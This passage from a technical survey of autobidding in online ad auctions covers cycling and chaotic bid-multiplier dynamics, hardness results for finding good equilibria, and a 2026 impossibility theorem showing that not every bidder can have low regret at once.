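Under this rule, the multiplier tracks the bidder's cumulative surplus, as the ROI variable of Lucier and colleagues does. If a multiplier starts at 2 and is 3 after 1,000 units of time, the bidder has received $1 more in value than it has paid. Every bidder therefore meets its target on average as long as the multipliers stay bounded, whatever path the bids take.

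Paes Leme and colleagues proved that with two bidders, the rule leads to an equilibrium in markets where values vary smoothly and the multipliers stay bounded. They plot the two multipliers as a point on a plane and follow a small patch of starting points over time. When a bidder's multiplier is above 1, raising it wins only additional items that cost more than they are worth to the bidder, so its surplus falls. This makes the patch shrink. If the multipliers could cycle, the region inside the cycle would keep the same area, which is impossible if every patch shrinks. With three bidders, volumes shrink in the same way, but a loop in space encloses no volume, so the argument doesn't rule out cycles.

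A market can converge to a bad equilibrium. In the earlier symmetric market, where each bidder values its favourite item at $2 and the other at $1, the efficient equilibrium is unstable. If one bidder starts slightly higher, its rival pays more and cuts its bid. The first bidder then has more surplus and raises its bid further. Eventually one bidder wins both items, for a total value of $3 instead of $4.

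### The three-bidder ring

Cycles can appear with as few as three bidders. Suppose the platform sells three items, each worth two thirds of a dollar to one bidder and one third to another.

| Item | Worth 67 cents to | Worth 33 cents to |
|---|---|---|
| A | Bidder 1 | Bidder 3 |
| B | Bidder 2 | Bidder 1 |
| C | Bidder 3 | Bidder 2 |

If every multiplier is 2, each bidder wins its favourite item for 67 cents and breaks even, so the market is in equilibrium. Suppose bidder 1's multiplier then rises to 2.1.

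1. The price of item B rises to 70 cents. Bidder 2 overspends and lowers its multiplier.
2. Bidder 2's lower bid makes item C cheaper. Bidder 3 now has a surplus and raises its multiplier.
3. Bidder 3's higher bid makes item A dearer. Bidder 1 overspends and lowers its multiplier.

Bidder 1's multiplier soon drops below 2, and the chain then reverses. Bidder 2's multiplier rises, bidder 3's falls and bidder 1's rises again. The table shows the three multipliers over time.

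| Time | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Bidder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.10 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.08 | 1.90 | 2.05 |
| 6 | 1.98 | 1.86 | 2.17 |
| 9 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.26 |
| 12 | 1.53 | 2.37 | 2.10 |
| 15 | 1.70 | 2.80 | 1.50 |

While every item stays with the same winner, a bidder's multiplier has no effect on what that bidder pays, so nothing damps the swings and they grow. At time 15, bidder 2 bids 93 cents for item C and is about to outbid bidder 3, who bids $1 and is still cutting its bid. Winning C would cost bidder 2 far more than the 33 cents the item is worth to that bidder, and such losses eventually limit the swings.

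With fixed values, the later path of the multipliers depends on how the auction breaks ties, so Paes Leme and colleagues drew the values from narrow distributions around two thirds and one third. In their simulations, the multipliers approached the same cycle from three random starting points. Yang and colleagues later found that the ring also cycles when the bidders are utility maximizers with budgets and when they update in separate rounds, with linear regret for every bidder.

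The behavior of a ring of bidders depends on whether their number is odd or even. A higher bid by one bidder lowers the next bidder's bid, so each link reverses the direction of a change. With an odd number of bidders, a rise comes back as a fall and the multipliers oscillate, as they did in a simulated ring of five. With an even number, a rise comes back as a further rise and the bidders lock into alternating high and low multipliers, as they did in a simulated ring of four. Biologists had already found the same pattern in models of genes that suppress one another in a ring. When Paes Leme and colleagues linked three rings of three bidders each, the multipliers followed a *quasi-periodic* path, which combines cycles of different lengths and never exactly repeats.

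Whether bids settle depends partly on the auction format. In a first-price auction, a bidder that uses a single multiplier α has a surplus of (1 − α) times the value it wins, so α moves towards 1 in any market. Paes Leme and colleagues also simulated auctions in which the winner paid a weighted average of its own bid and the second-highest bid. In one market of linked rings, the bids settled once the winner's own bid had a weight of about 15%. However, a single multiplier is generally not the best strategy when a bidder's own bid affects the price, so real bidders might not keep to one.

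Pacing may also converge in many second-price markets. *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets* (2026) gives conditions that guarantee a unique equilibrium and convergence to it. The analysis depends on how a bidder's spending responds to its rivals' multipliers. This includes the response that drives the ring, where a rival raises the price of an item the bidder keeps winning.

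### What a market can imitate

Paes Leme and colleagues also proved that bidders can reproduce any *linear dynamical system*, in which every quantity changes at a rate that is a weighted sum of all the quantities. For any such system, there is a market whose multipliers follow the same path over any finite period, apart from a change of scale. The market is built from items that one bidder always wins at a price set by another's bid. When the other bidder's multiplier goes up, the winner's rises more slowly or falls faster. Competition produces only negative influences like this one, so the construction adds bidders whose multipliers move in the opposite direction to the originals' to produce positive ones. In one example with six bidders and 26 items, the first two multipliers trace a circle.

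Markets can also imitate logic circuits, with a high multiplier standing for "true" and a low one for "false". The construction uses the NOR gate, whose output is true only if all inputs are false. One bidder represents the output. It always wins a first item, whose price the input bidders set, and it can buy a second item only at a loss. If every input bidder bids low, the first item is cheap and the surplus covers the loss on the second, so the output bidder's multiplier goes up. If any input bidder bids high, the first item leaves no surplus, and the output bidder's multiplier stays low.

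NOR gates are enough to build any logic circuit, so these markets can carry out any computation that a circuit can. If the circuit has no loops, the multipliers settle at the correct answer from almost any starting point. If it has loops, there may be no consistent answer. For example, in a ring of three NOT gates, each gate would have to be true exactly when the one before it is false, which is impossible with three gates. The multipliers in the matching market keep oscillating.

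### Chaos in continuous time

A *chaotic* system stays within bounds, but tiny differences in its starting point grow until they change its whole path. Linear systems cannot be chaotic, and cycles and quasi-periodic paths are not chaotic either. In *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (February 2026), Anagnostides, Gemp, Piliouras and Spendlove built a market that imitates Chua's circuit, a simple electronic circuit that engineers have studied since the 1980s as a standard example of chaos. Two voltages and one current describe the circuit's state. Its only nonlinear component has a current that forms a bent line when plotted against the voltage across it.

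The construction uses the same continuous-time rule and needs three components.

Suppose a bidder values three items at $1 each and faces no rivals, only reserve prices of $1.20, $1.40 and $1.70. When its multiplier passes 1.2, it buys the first item and loses 20 cents. It loses another 40 cents at 1.4 and another 70 cents at 1.7. With enough items at suitable reserve prices, its surplus can approximate any falling curve as closely as desired, apart from a constant. Where the circuit's curve rises, the construction subtracts a straight line to make it fall and adds the line back elsewhere.

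**A mirror image.** An extra bidder keeps its multiplier ᾱ close to 3 − α, where α belongs to the original bidder. Its items and reserve prices make it follow

dᾱ/dt = λ × (3 − α − ᾱ)

If α is 1.3, ᾱ moves toward 1.7 at a rate set by the constant λ. With λ = 100, ᾱ closes 63% of any gap in 0.01 units of time.

A rise in α can push another bidder's multiplier up (a positive influence) if the mirror bidder sets the price of an item that the other bidder wins. When α rises, ᾱ falls and the item gets cheaper, so the other bidder has more surplus, which pushes its multiplier up.

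With these components, the four researchers proved that a market can imitate any system that stays bounded, even under small disturbances, and in which each variable's rate of change is a weighted sum of all the variables plus a continuous function of that variable alone. The market can match these rates of change to within any chosen error. The theorem does not cover systems that multiply variables together, such as the Lorenz equations from weather modelling.

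This proof does not by itself show that the market is chaotic, because a small error in the rates can lead to a very different path, and a disturbed version of a chaotic system need not be chaotic. In 1997, Zbigniew Galias proved with a computer that the original circuit is chaotic by showing that its paths stretch and fold certain regions in a particular way. The 2026 researchers checked numerically that the market's paths do the same when λ is large enough, but without the exact error control needed for a proof.

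They also measured the gap between nearby paths when λ = 100 and found that it grew by about 15% per unit of time. At that rate, a gap of one millionth would reach a tenth after about 80 units. The evidence for chaos is strong, but in continuous time only the imitation has been fully proved.

### Chaos from large steps

Real programs update in separate rounds, and for these *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* contains a complete proof in a very small market. It is the symmetric market again, with two bidders and two items worth $2 and $1. After each round, a bidder updates its multiplier by

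new α = α × e^(η × surplus)

where η is the step size. If both start with the same multiplier, they stay equal. Each wins its favourite item and pays α dollars, so its surplus is 2 − α. The step size determines what follows.

| Step size η | Behaviour of the shared multiplier |
|---|---|
| below 1 | settles at 2 if it starts nearby |
| about 1.10 | can alternate between 1 and 3 |
| 1.61 or more | chaotic |

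For the last row, the researchers found a cycle that repeats every three rounds. Li and Yorke proved in 1975 that a system of this kind with such a cycle also has cycles of every other length, and an infinite set of starting points whose paths repeatedly come close together and separate again. That set may be so sparse that a random starting point is almost never in it.

The result depends on unrealistic conditions. With a step size of 1.61, a surplus of $1 multiplies the bid by five in one round. In a campaign of a million rounds, the welfare theorems use steps on the order of 0.001, so the same surplus would change the bid by about 0.1%. The proof also requires both bidders to start with the same multiplier. The chaos disappears if bidders cannot use multipliers below 1, which are never useful in a second-price auction, and the bids then settle into a two-round cycle. The continuous-time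 construction avoids these weaknesses, but it needs a specially designed market.

### Unpredictable bids and welfare

Under the continuous-time rule, the guarantee of half the optimum holds even when the dynamics are chaotic. Every multiplier is at least 1, so the steps of the equilibrium proof also show that value plus payments is at least the optimum at every moment, not just at equilibrium. Over a long period, a bidder's payments exceed the value it receives by at most the fall in its multiplier, so average welfare is at least half the optimum, minus an error that shrinks as the period gets longer.

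Welfare can stay at its maximum while the bids move. In the ring, every item stays with the bidder that values it most throughout the table, so total value remains $2. Only prices change, with item C going from 67 to 93 cents. In the chaotic two-bidder market, both bidders always bid alike, so welfare stays at $4. Average revenue in the simulation also approached $4, the same as in equilibrium.

Large steps can reduce welfare substantially, however. Suppose a single bidder can buy items worth $1 per unit, spread evenly over all reserve prices from zero upwards. At equilibrium its multiplier is 2, and it buys $2 of value for $2 each round. If it adds η times its surplus to its multiplier after each round, with η = 3, the multiplier becomes chaotic and follows the *logistic map*, a textbook model of chaos. The bidder then gets only $1.33 of value per round on average. The average is low because,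 when the multiplier overshoots, the loss is so large that the next update drops the multiplier close to zero, and the bidder buys almost nothing for several rounds. The lower limit of 1 on multipliers would prevent this.

In a chaotic market, small errors in a platform's estimates of values or current bids would make a simulation of next month's bids worthless, so the platform could not tell advertisers which auctions they would win or at what price. Long-run averages may still be predictable.

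### Why a platform cannot simply choose a good equilibrium

A platform that runs all the programs could ignore their learning rules, calculate a good equilibrium and set the multipliers itself, but finding any equilibrium is PPAD-hard in general. In their other February 2026 paper, Anagnostides and colleagues showed that finding a good one is hard even in markets where finding some equilibrium is easy.

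They proved that for any ε > 0, it is *NP-hard* to find an autobidding equilibrium whose welfare is within a factor of 2 − ε of the best equilibrium's. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and most researchers believe that no polynomial-time method can solve them. If so, no efficient method can guarantee more than half the optimal welfare in every market, and every equilibrium achieves at least that much. It is also NP-hard to decide whether a market has an equilibrium with noticeably more than half the optimal welfare. Li and Tang had earlier proved hardness only for some unspecified factor, which could have been very close to 1.

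The proof starts from a problem called *label cover*. Each node in a network must receive one label from a fixed list, and each edge has a rule about which pairs of labels its two ends may have. It is NP-hard to tell networks in which some labelling satisfies every rule from networks in which no labelling satisfies more than a tiny share of them. Anagnostides and colleagues turn the network into a market.

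1. **Labels.** Each node has one bidder per label. All of them value one item at the same very large amount, K. The winner pays K times the second-highest multiplier, so it can break even only if all the other multipliers are close to 1. At most one bidder per node can therefore have a high multiplier, and that bidder marks the chosen label.
2. **Rules.** For each edge and each permitted pair of labels, further bidders act as logic gates. The final one has a high multiplier only if the nodes at both ends have chosen that pair.
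3. **Surplus.** Each edge has its own bidder, which always wins an item worth $1 to it. If the edge's rule holds, one of the gate bidders pushes the price up to about $1. Otherwise the item is almost free.
4. **Welfare.** The edge bidder also competes for a second item, worth $1 to another bidder and almost nothing to the edge bidder. If it has surplus from the first item, it spends the surplus on taking the second.

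The last step repeats the earlier two-item market that loses almost half the optimum. An edge contributes about $2 if its rule holds and about $1 otherwise. The values in the first two steps are scaled down so that they hardly affect the total. With 1,000 edges, the best equilibrium yields about $2,000 if some labelling satisfies every rule, but at most about $1,010 if no labelling satisfies more than 1% of them. A method that always came within a factor of 1.9 of the best equilibrium would distinguish the two cases.

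Revenue is even harder to improve. Without the second item, the platform earns about $1 from each edge whose rule holds and almost nothing from the others. It is therefore NP-hard to find an equilibrium whose revenue is within any constant factor of the best.

If the platform sets reserve prices from the value estimates of accuracy γ described earlier, the proven hardness threshold falls to 2/(1 + γ), which matches the guarantee for reserves combined with boosts. Reserves alone guarantee only 2 − γ, which leaves a gap between their guarantee and the threshold.

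These results cover worst-case markets in which a platform chooses among the equilibria of a given second-price auction. They do not rule out methods that work well in typical markets, or gains from changing the auction.

### Steering programs that are still learning

Bidding programs often do not reach equilibrium, so a platform might look for a good sequence of multipliers instead. Anagnostides and colleagues define a *responsive learning sequence* by three loose conditions. Every bidder must approximately meet its ROI target on average. No bidder may set its multiplier below its safe minimum, the level up to which raising it could never hurt the bidder. If a bidder's cumulative surplus stays large throughout a long stretch of rounds, its average multiplier over that stretch must be noticeably above its safe minimum or at the maximum allowed.

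Without the third condition, a program could always bid its exact value and meet its target in every round, however much surplus it left unspent. One simple rule that satisfies all three conditions uses the safe minimum when total value is below total payments and the maximum otherwise.

It is NP-hard to find a responsive learning sequence whose welfare is within a factor of 2e/(2e − 1) − ε of the best such sequence. Since 2e/(2e − 1) is about 1.23, no efficient method can always secure more than about 82% of the best welfare unless P = NP. The threshold comes from *maximum cover*, the problem of choosing a fixed number of sets that together contain as many elements as possible. It is NP-hard to tell whether some choice covers every element or every choice covers at most about 63% (1 − 1/e) of them. In the corresponding market, a covered element adds about $2 of welfare and an uncovered one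 about $1. The average per element is therefore about $2 in the first case and at most about $1.63 in the second, a ratio of about 1.23.

The threshold is lower than for equilibria because label cover requires chains of logic gates, which may not work reliably when bidders are learning. In an equilibrium, each gate bidder's multiplier has to match its inputs. A learning program has to respond only on average over long stretches, so at any moment a gate's output may not reflect its inputs, and the errors could pass along the chain. Maximum cover uses only the first step of the construction, which has no such gates and still works in most rounds, because a bidder that often paid a high price for the very valuable item would miss its ROI target.

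The program of Lucier and colleagues guarantees half the optimum while it learns, and the hardness proof rules out a general guarantee above about 82% of the best learning sequence. It is still unknown whether a platform could efficiently steer its bidders to a result between these two levels in every market.

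## Why not every bidder can have low regret at once, October 2026

Individual bidders can have high regret even when the market is guaranteed half the optimal liquid welfare. Gaitonde and colleagues left open whether any bidding programs could give all bidders vanishing regret at once. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues proved that no efficient programs can do this in every second-price market, unless PPAD-hard problems have efficient algorithms.

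Finding a pacing equilibrium is computationally hard, which implies that bids will not always converge. This left open whether every bidder could have low regret at once, because in many games players can avoid regret without converging. If two people play rock-paper-scissors and both rotate through the three moves in step, they tie every time, and neither would have done better on average by always playing the same move. Neither has any regret, although their play never settles. Bidders with budgets or ROI targets generally cannot do this, because they lose value when they change their bids.

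### What the theorem rules out

In the model, n bidders compete in T second-price auctions. Before each round, every bidder commits to a bid multiplier. The platform then draws the bidders' values from a fixed distribution, independently of earlier rounds, though values within a round may be related. The bidders are either all utility maximizers with budgets or all value maximizers with ROI targets.

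Regret measures how far a bidder falls short of the best set of impressions it could have bought within its limits, given its rivals' actual bids. In a second-price auction, a single fixed multiplier matches that set to within one impression, so this benchmark is essentially the usual one.

Take any ε between 0 and 1, any bidding method that runs in polynomial time, and any campaign length T that is a polynomial in n and grows at least in proportion to it. Unless PPAD-hard problems have polynomial-time randomized algorithms, there are arbitrarily large markets in which at least one bidder has

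expected regret > T/(C × n^ε)  or  expected constraint violation > T/(C × n^ε)

The constant C does not depend on n, T or ε. For a budget, the violation is the amount overspent. For an ROI target r, it is r times the payments, minus the value won. The theorem needs the second alternative because a bidder could always reduce its regret by breaking its limits.

The bound excludes every regret guarantee of the form T^a with a below 1. For example, if T = n², regret of T^0.99 equals T/n^0.02. The theorem with ε = 0.01 rules that out, because its lower bound, T/(C × n^0.01), is larger once n is large enough. A single bidder in a stationary market, however, can keep its regret to about √T. Yang and colleagues describe the theorem's result as linear growth, but it does not exclude rates just below linear, such as T/log n.

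The result does not depend on how the auction breaks ties. It also holds even if the platform runs all the programs and chooses their multipliers jointly.

### Why an unsteady bid loses value

Suppose a utility maximizer values every impression at $1, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1. The bidder alternates between bidding 40 and 60 cents.

| | Bid | Average payment | Average profit |
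|---|---|---|---|
| Odd rounds | 40 cents | 8 cents | 32 cents |
| Even rounds | 60 cents | 18 cents | 42 cents |
| Average of the two | | 13 cents | 37 cents |
| Steady bid | 51 cents | 13 cents | 38 cents |

The steady bid costs the same as the alternating bids and earns about 1 cent more per round, or $99 over 10,000 rounds. The alternating bidder earns less because it buys impressions for 55 cents in even rounds and passes up others that cost 45 cents in odd rounds.

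Yang and colleagues turn this into a general bound, using what can be called the *constraint price*, λ. It is the extra cost that a bidder attaches to each dollar it spends because its budget is limited. (It is unrelated to the λ in the smoothness argument.) A bidder with λ = 0.5 buys an impression only if it gets at least $1.50 of value per dollar. For a utility maximizer with a budget, λ equals the pacing variable μ. For a value maximizer with an ROI target r, λ is the price of using up slack, and

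λ = 1/(αr − 1)

where α is the bid multiplier. With r = 1 and α = 3, for example, λ is 0.5, while μ is −0.67.

For a bidder with a budget, the bound is

regret ≥ (σ/2) × Σ (λₜ − average λ)² + λ* × unused budget − gap

λₜ is the constraint price in round t, and λ* is the best fixed constraint price in hindsight. The gap is at most the highest possible value of one impression. It arises because the benchmark cannot buy part of an impression. For an ROI target, unused slack takes the place of unused budget.

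The number σ measures how sensitive the bidder's spending is to λ. If σ is 0.5, raising λ by 0.1 cuts spending by at least 5 cents per round. Suppose such a bidder uses up its budget, but its λ is always 0.2 above or below its average. Over 10,000 rounds, its regret is at least

0.5/2 × 10,000 × 0.2² = 100

minus the small gap. For the bidder that alternates between 40 and 60 cents, λ alternates between 1.5 and 0.67, and σ is about 0.064. The bound is then about $55, compared with the true loss of $99.

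For each round, the proof uses a function D(λ), equal to ρλ plus the most the bidder could gain in that round if every dollar it paid cost it an extra λ. The function is convex, and its slope at λ is ρ minus the payment.

1. The tangent to the curve at λₜ reaches a height at λ = 0 equal to the bidder's actual profit in that round.
2. At λ*, the same tangent has a height equal to the actual profit plus λ* × (ρ − payment).
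3. The best profit in hindsight is the total height of the curves at λ*, minus the gap.
4. Regret is therefore the total distance between the curves and their tangents at λ*, plus λ* times the unused budget, minus the gap.
5. A curve whose slope rises at a rate of at least σ lies at least (σ/2) × (λₜ − λ*)² above its tangent. Squared distances from λ* add up to at least as much as squared distances from the average, which gives the bound.

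Yang and colleagues suggest that platforms could monitor swings in multipliers as a visible sign of regret. But a bidder that always bids far too little has high regret even though its multiplier is steady. Multipliers can also swing without adding regret. If a bidder values every impression at $4 and the highest rival bid is always $1, every multiplier between 0.3 and 0.9 wins every impression at the same price. Then σ is zero, and the bound doesn't imply any regret.

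### Reading an equilibrium off the bidders' history

Now suppose that every bidder had low regret and stayed close to its limits. According to the bound, each bidder's λ would be nearly constant, and any bidder whose λ* was clearly above zero would spend almost its whole budget. These are nearly the conditions for a pacing equilibrium, and a computer could construct an approximate one from the record of the auctions:

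1. Average each bidder's λ over the campaign and convert the average to a multiplier.
2. Set aside the rounds in which any bidder's λ was far from its average. There are few of them. If the squared deviations, summed over all bidders, average 0.0001 per round, then in at most 4% of rounds is any bidder more than 0.05 from its average.
3. Keep the actual winners in the remaining rounds. In the rounds set aside, give each impression to the bidder that would win it under the average multipliers.
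4. Divide each type of impression among the bidders according to how often each received it.

In the resulting outcome, every winner bids close to the highest bid, no one overspends by much, and any bidder with money left bids close to its full value. But finding such an outcome is PPAD-hard. The proof builds on Zhengyang Liu's 2026 version of that result, which covers any constant error below 100%. If an efficient bidding method gave every bidder low regret, a computer could simulate all the bidders and find an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time. The simulation would succeed with probability at least two thirds, so the theorem assumes that no randomized algorithm can solve PPAD-hard problems efficiently.

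### Smoothing, random draws and bystanders

The hard markets contain a fixed list of impressions with fixed values. A small change in a multiplier often makes no difference to what a bidder buys, so σ is zero and multipliers may swing without adding to regret. Yang and colleagues therefore add a small share of other impressions. For each of these, the platform picks two bidders at random and draws their values uniformly between zero and the maximum, while all other bidders value the impression at zero. Any change in a multiplier now changes what the bidder can expect to buy. The share is small enough that an approximate equilibrium of the new market is also one for the original.

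Smoothing makes σ positive but very small. With ten bidders, values of at most $1, budgets of 50 cents per round and a 1% share of extra impressions, the proof guarantees a σ of about 0.00008. Swings of 0.2 over 10,000 rounds would then add less than 2 cents to the bound.

The argument is simplest in a *fluid* market, where every round sells a little of every type of impression, in proportion to its probability. Real auctions sell one impression at a time, so chance affects who gets what. The proof connects the two by running the bidding method on random impressions and using the same multipliers in the fluid market. Bidders choose their multipliers before the platform draws the values, so their average payments are the same in both markets. The difference in a bidder's regret between the markets grows only a little faster than √T, where T is the number of rounds. With a million rounds, values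 of at most $1 and budgets of 50 cents per round, the expected difference is at most about $6,400, or 0.6 cents a round.

So far, the argument rules out only regret below about T/s⁴ in a market with s bidders. To extend this to T/n^ε for any small ε, the proof places the hard market inside a much larger one. In each round, a coin flip decides whether the platform sells an impression for the s original bidders or one for the bystanders, who all value their impressions equally and have plenty of money. The total number of bidders, n, is at least s⁹ and large enough that n^ε is at least s⁴.

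With ten original bidders and ε = 0.5, the market has a billion bidders, and all but ten are bystanders. The bystanders can avoid regret by bidding their full value, so a platform might still give low regret to nearly all bidders, even though the theorem rules out promising it to every one.

The constant C is also enormous. It is above 10^44,000 in the proof for budgets and above 10^100 in the proof for ROI targets, even after Yang and colleagues used the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 to improve various constants. In a market of realistic size, the formula's lower bound on regret is therefore practically zero. The theorem establishes that no general guarantee of vanishing regret exists, but estimating how much bidders lose in practice requires other evidence.

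The proof for ROI targets needs further steps because multipliers have no upper limit, so prices don't either. It adds a type of impression that only one randomly chosen bidder wants, which gives every bidder some free value and keeps λ* bounded. It then discards a small share of rounds with extreme bids and caps the multipliers in the rest. The cap doesn't change who wins the original impressions, because if two bidders with extremely high multipliers wanted the same one, its price would be far more than their ROI targets allow.

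### Linear regret on the three-bidder ring

Common programs can fail even in small markets. Yang and colleagues simulated the three-bidder ring, where each bidder sets the price of an impression that the next bidder wins. They ran it with budgets and with ROI targets.

One group of simulations used *PID controllers*, which adjust a setting according to how far a measurement is from its target. Platforms often use them for pacing. With ROI targets, the controller was the continuous-time rule from the earlier ring simulations. With budgets, the multiplier changed at a rate equal to the per-round budget minus spending. The multipliers cycled, and each bidder's regret grew linearly.

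Another group used *online mirror descent*, a family of gradient methods, in separate rounds of fluid auctions. The *Euclidean* version adds a small correction to λ each round. With a budget, this is the small-step rule of Balseiro and Gur. The *entropic* version multiplies λ by a factor close to 1. Both cycled with a constant step size and still had linear regret with steps of order 1/√T.

Smaller steps do not help because they slow the cycle without shrinking the swings. Suppose the platform sells one of the ring's three impressions in each round, and a bidder's multiplier changes by η times its surplus. While the swings are small, one cycle takes about 65/η rounds. A million rounds with η = 0.001 gives about 15 cycles of 65,000 rounds each, and 100 million rounds with η = 0.0001 gives about 150 cycles of 650,000 rounds each. Once the swings reach their full size, λ varies as much as it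 does with larger steps, so the average loss per round is the same.

The ring is a problem only for these programs, because its equilibrium is easy to find. With ROI targets, if a platform fixed all three multipliers at 2, no bidder would have regret. The theorem is needed for large markets where no efficient method can find such multipliers.

### Why regret seemed to vanish in earlier simulations

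The earlier experiments had more favourable results, with regret growing more slowly than T in the 16-bidder markets of Lucier and colleagues and more slowly than T^(3/5) for the small-step rule on the Bing data of Gaitonde and colleagues. These results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that bad markets exist.

The structure of competition probably explains much of the difference. On the ring, one particular rival sets the price of the impression a bidder normally wins, so every change in that rival's multiplier affects the bidder. The hard markets with budgets are similar because exactly two bidders want each impression. In the 16-bidder markets, every bidder competed for every impression, so many rivals could set the price, and an increase in one rival's multiplier could offset a decrease in another's.

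The variance bound also explains how regret per round could fall in the 16-bidder markets even though the multipliers often did not settle. Movement in the multipliers adds much regret only if the swings stay large and spending responds to them. The bidders' combined budgets in those markets exceeded the most they could spend, so their budgets did not force them to keep correcting their bids.

A cycle can also be hard to see in a short run. With one impression per round and steps of 0.01, a small swing on the ring would take about 6,500 rounds to repeat, so a simulation of 9,000 rounds would contain little more than one cycle. Lucier and colleagues also plotted one bidder's multiplier averaged over several runs. If the runs cycled at different times, the average would look steadier than any single run.

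None of these experiments shows how common ring-like competition is on real platforms. A platform could check its records for multipliers that keep swinging and spending that changes with them.

### What bidders can still have

All bidders can have low regret if their programs converge quickly to an equilibrium, as they do under the strong monotonicity condition of Balseiro and Gur. In some markets with few bidders or few types of impression, a platform could also use a known exact algorithm to calculate the equilibrium and fix the multipliers. Low regret is also possible in extremely long campaigns, because bidders could spend the early rounds searching for an equilibrium by brute force. However, 20 bidders with only ten possible multipliers each would have 10^20 combinations to search.

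The large markets of Balseiro and Gur are another exception, since a bidder there gains almost nothing by abandoning the small-step rule. Size alone is not enough, because in the hard markets with budgets each bidder competes with a limited number of rivals, however many bidders there are in total.

The theorem applies to regret against the best result in hindsight. It does not cover the round-by-round spending benchmark of Gaitonde and colleagues, and it is still an open question whether all bidders can have vanishing regret against that benchmark at once.

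Bidders can also accept a fixed share of the best result. If a guarantee holds against any rivals, every bidder can have it at the same time, however the others learn. Balseiro and Gur proved such a guarantee for utility maximizers, although the share was only one eighth in the earlier example.

*Robust Temporal Guarantees in Budgeted Sequential Auctions* (Fikioris, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple algorithm for bidders who want to win as many rounds as possible. Over T rounds, it guarantees a bidder a share of the wins equal to its share of the total budget, minus an error of order √T. For example, a bidder with 20% of the total budget in a campaign of a million rounds wins at least 200,000 rounds, minus an error on the order of 1,000. The guarantee holds even if the rivals cooperate against the bidder, as long as they respect their own budgets. All bidders can have this guarantee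 at once because their budget shares add up to 100%.

The guarantee also prevents long stretches without wins. After an initial period of order √T × log T rounds, the bidder gets its proportional share of wins over any period of the campaign. Over periods of about √T rounds, the number of wins deviates from that share by at most a constant.

This goal avoids the impossibility result because it does not compare the bidder with what it could have won in hindsight. It suits an advertiser that values all impressions equally. On the ring, where each bidder values one impression twice as much as another and the third at zero, a bidder could get a third of the wins and still do badly.

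The theorem covers only second-price auctions. In first-price auctions, pacing equilibria are easy to compute, so a platform that knows the distribution of values can fix every bidder's multiplier at an equilibrium.

Value maximizers with budgets can all have low regret at once if they may not bid above their value. Suppose a bidder spends its whole budget with a multiplier of 0.5, so that it gets $2 of value per dollar. With a higher multiplier, it would get less value for the same budget. With a lower one, it would win no additional impressions. A bidder with money left is already bidding its full value. So apart from luck in the draws, no bidder has any regret relative to another fixed multiplier.

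Utility maximizers, however, can have large regret at the same equilibrium. For example, the bidder without rivals pays $1 for an impression it could have won for 1 cent, so its regret grows by 99 cents a round. The theorem does not show whether efficient programs can give low regret to all utility maximizers with budgets in first-price auctions.
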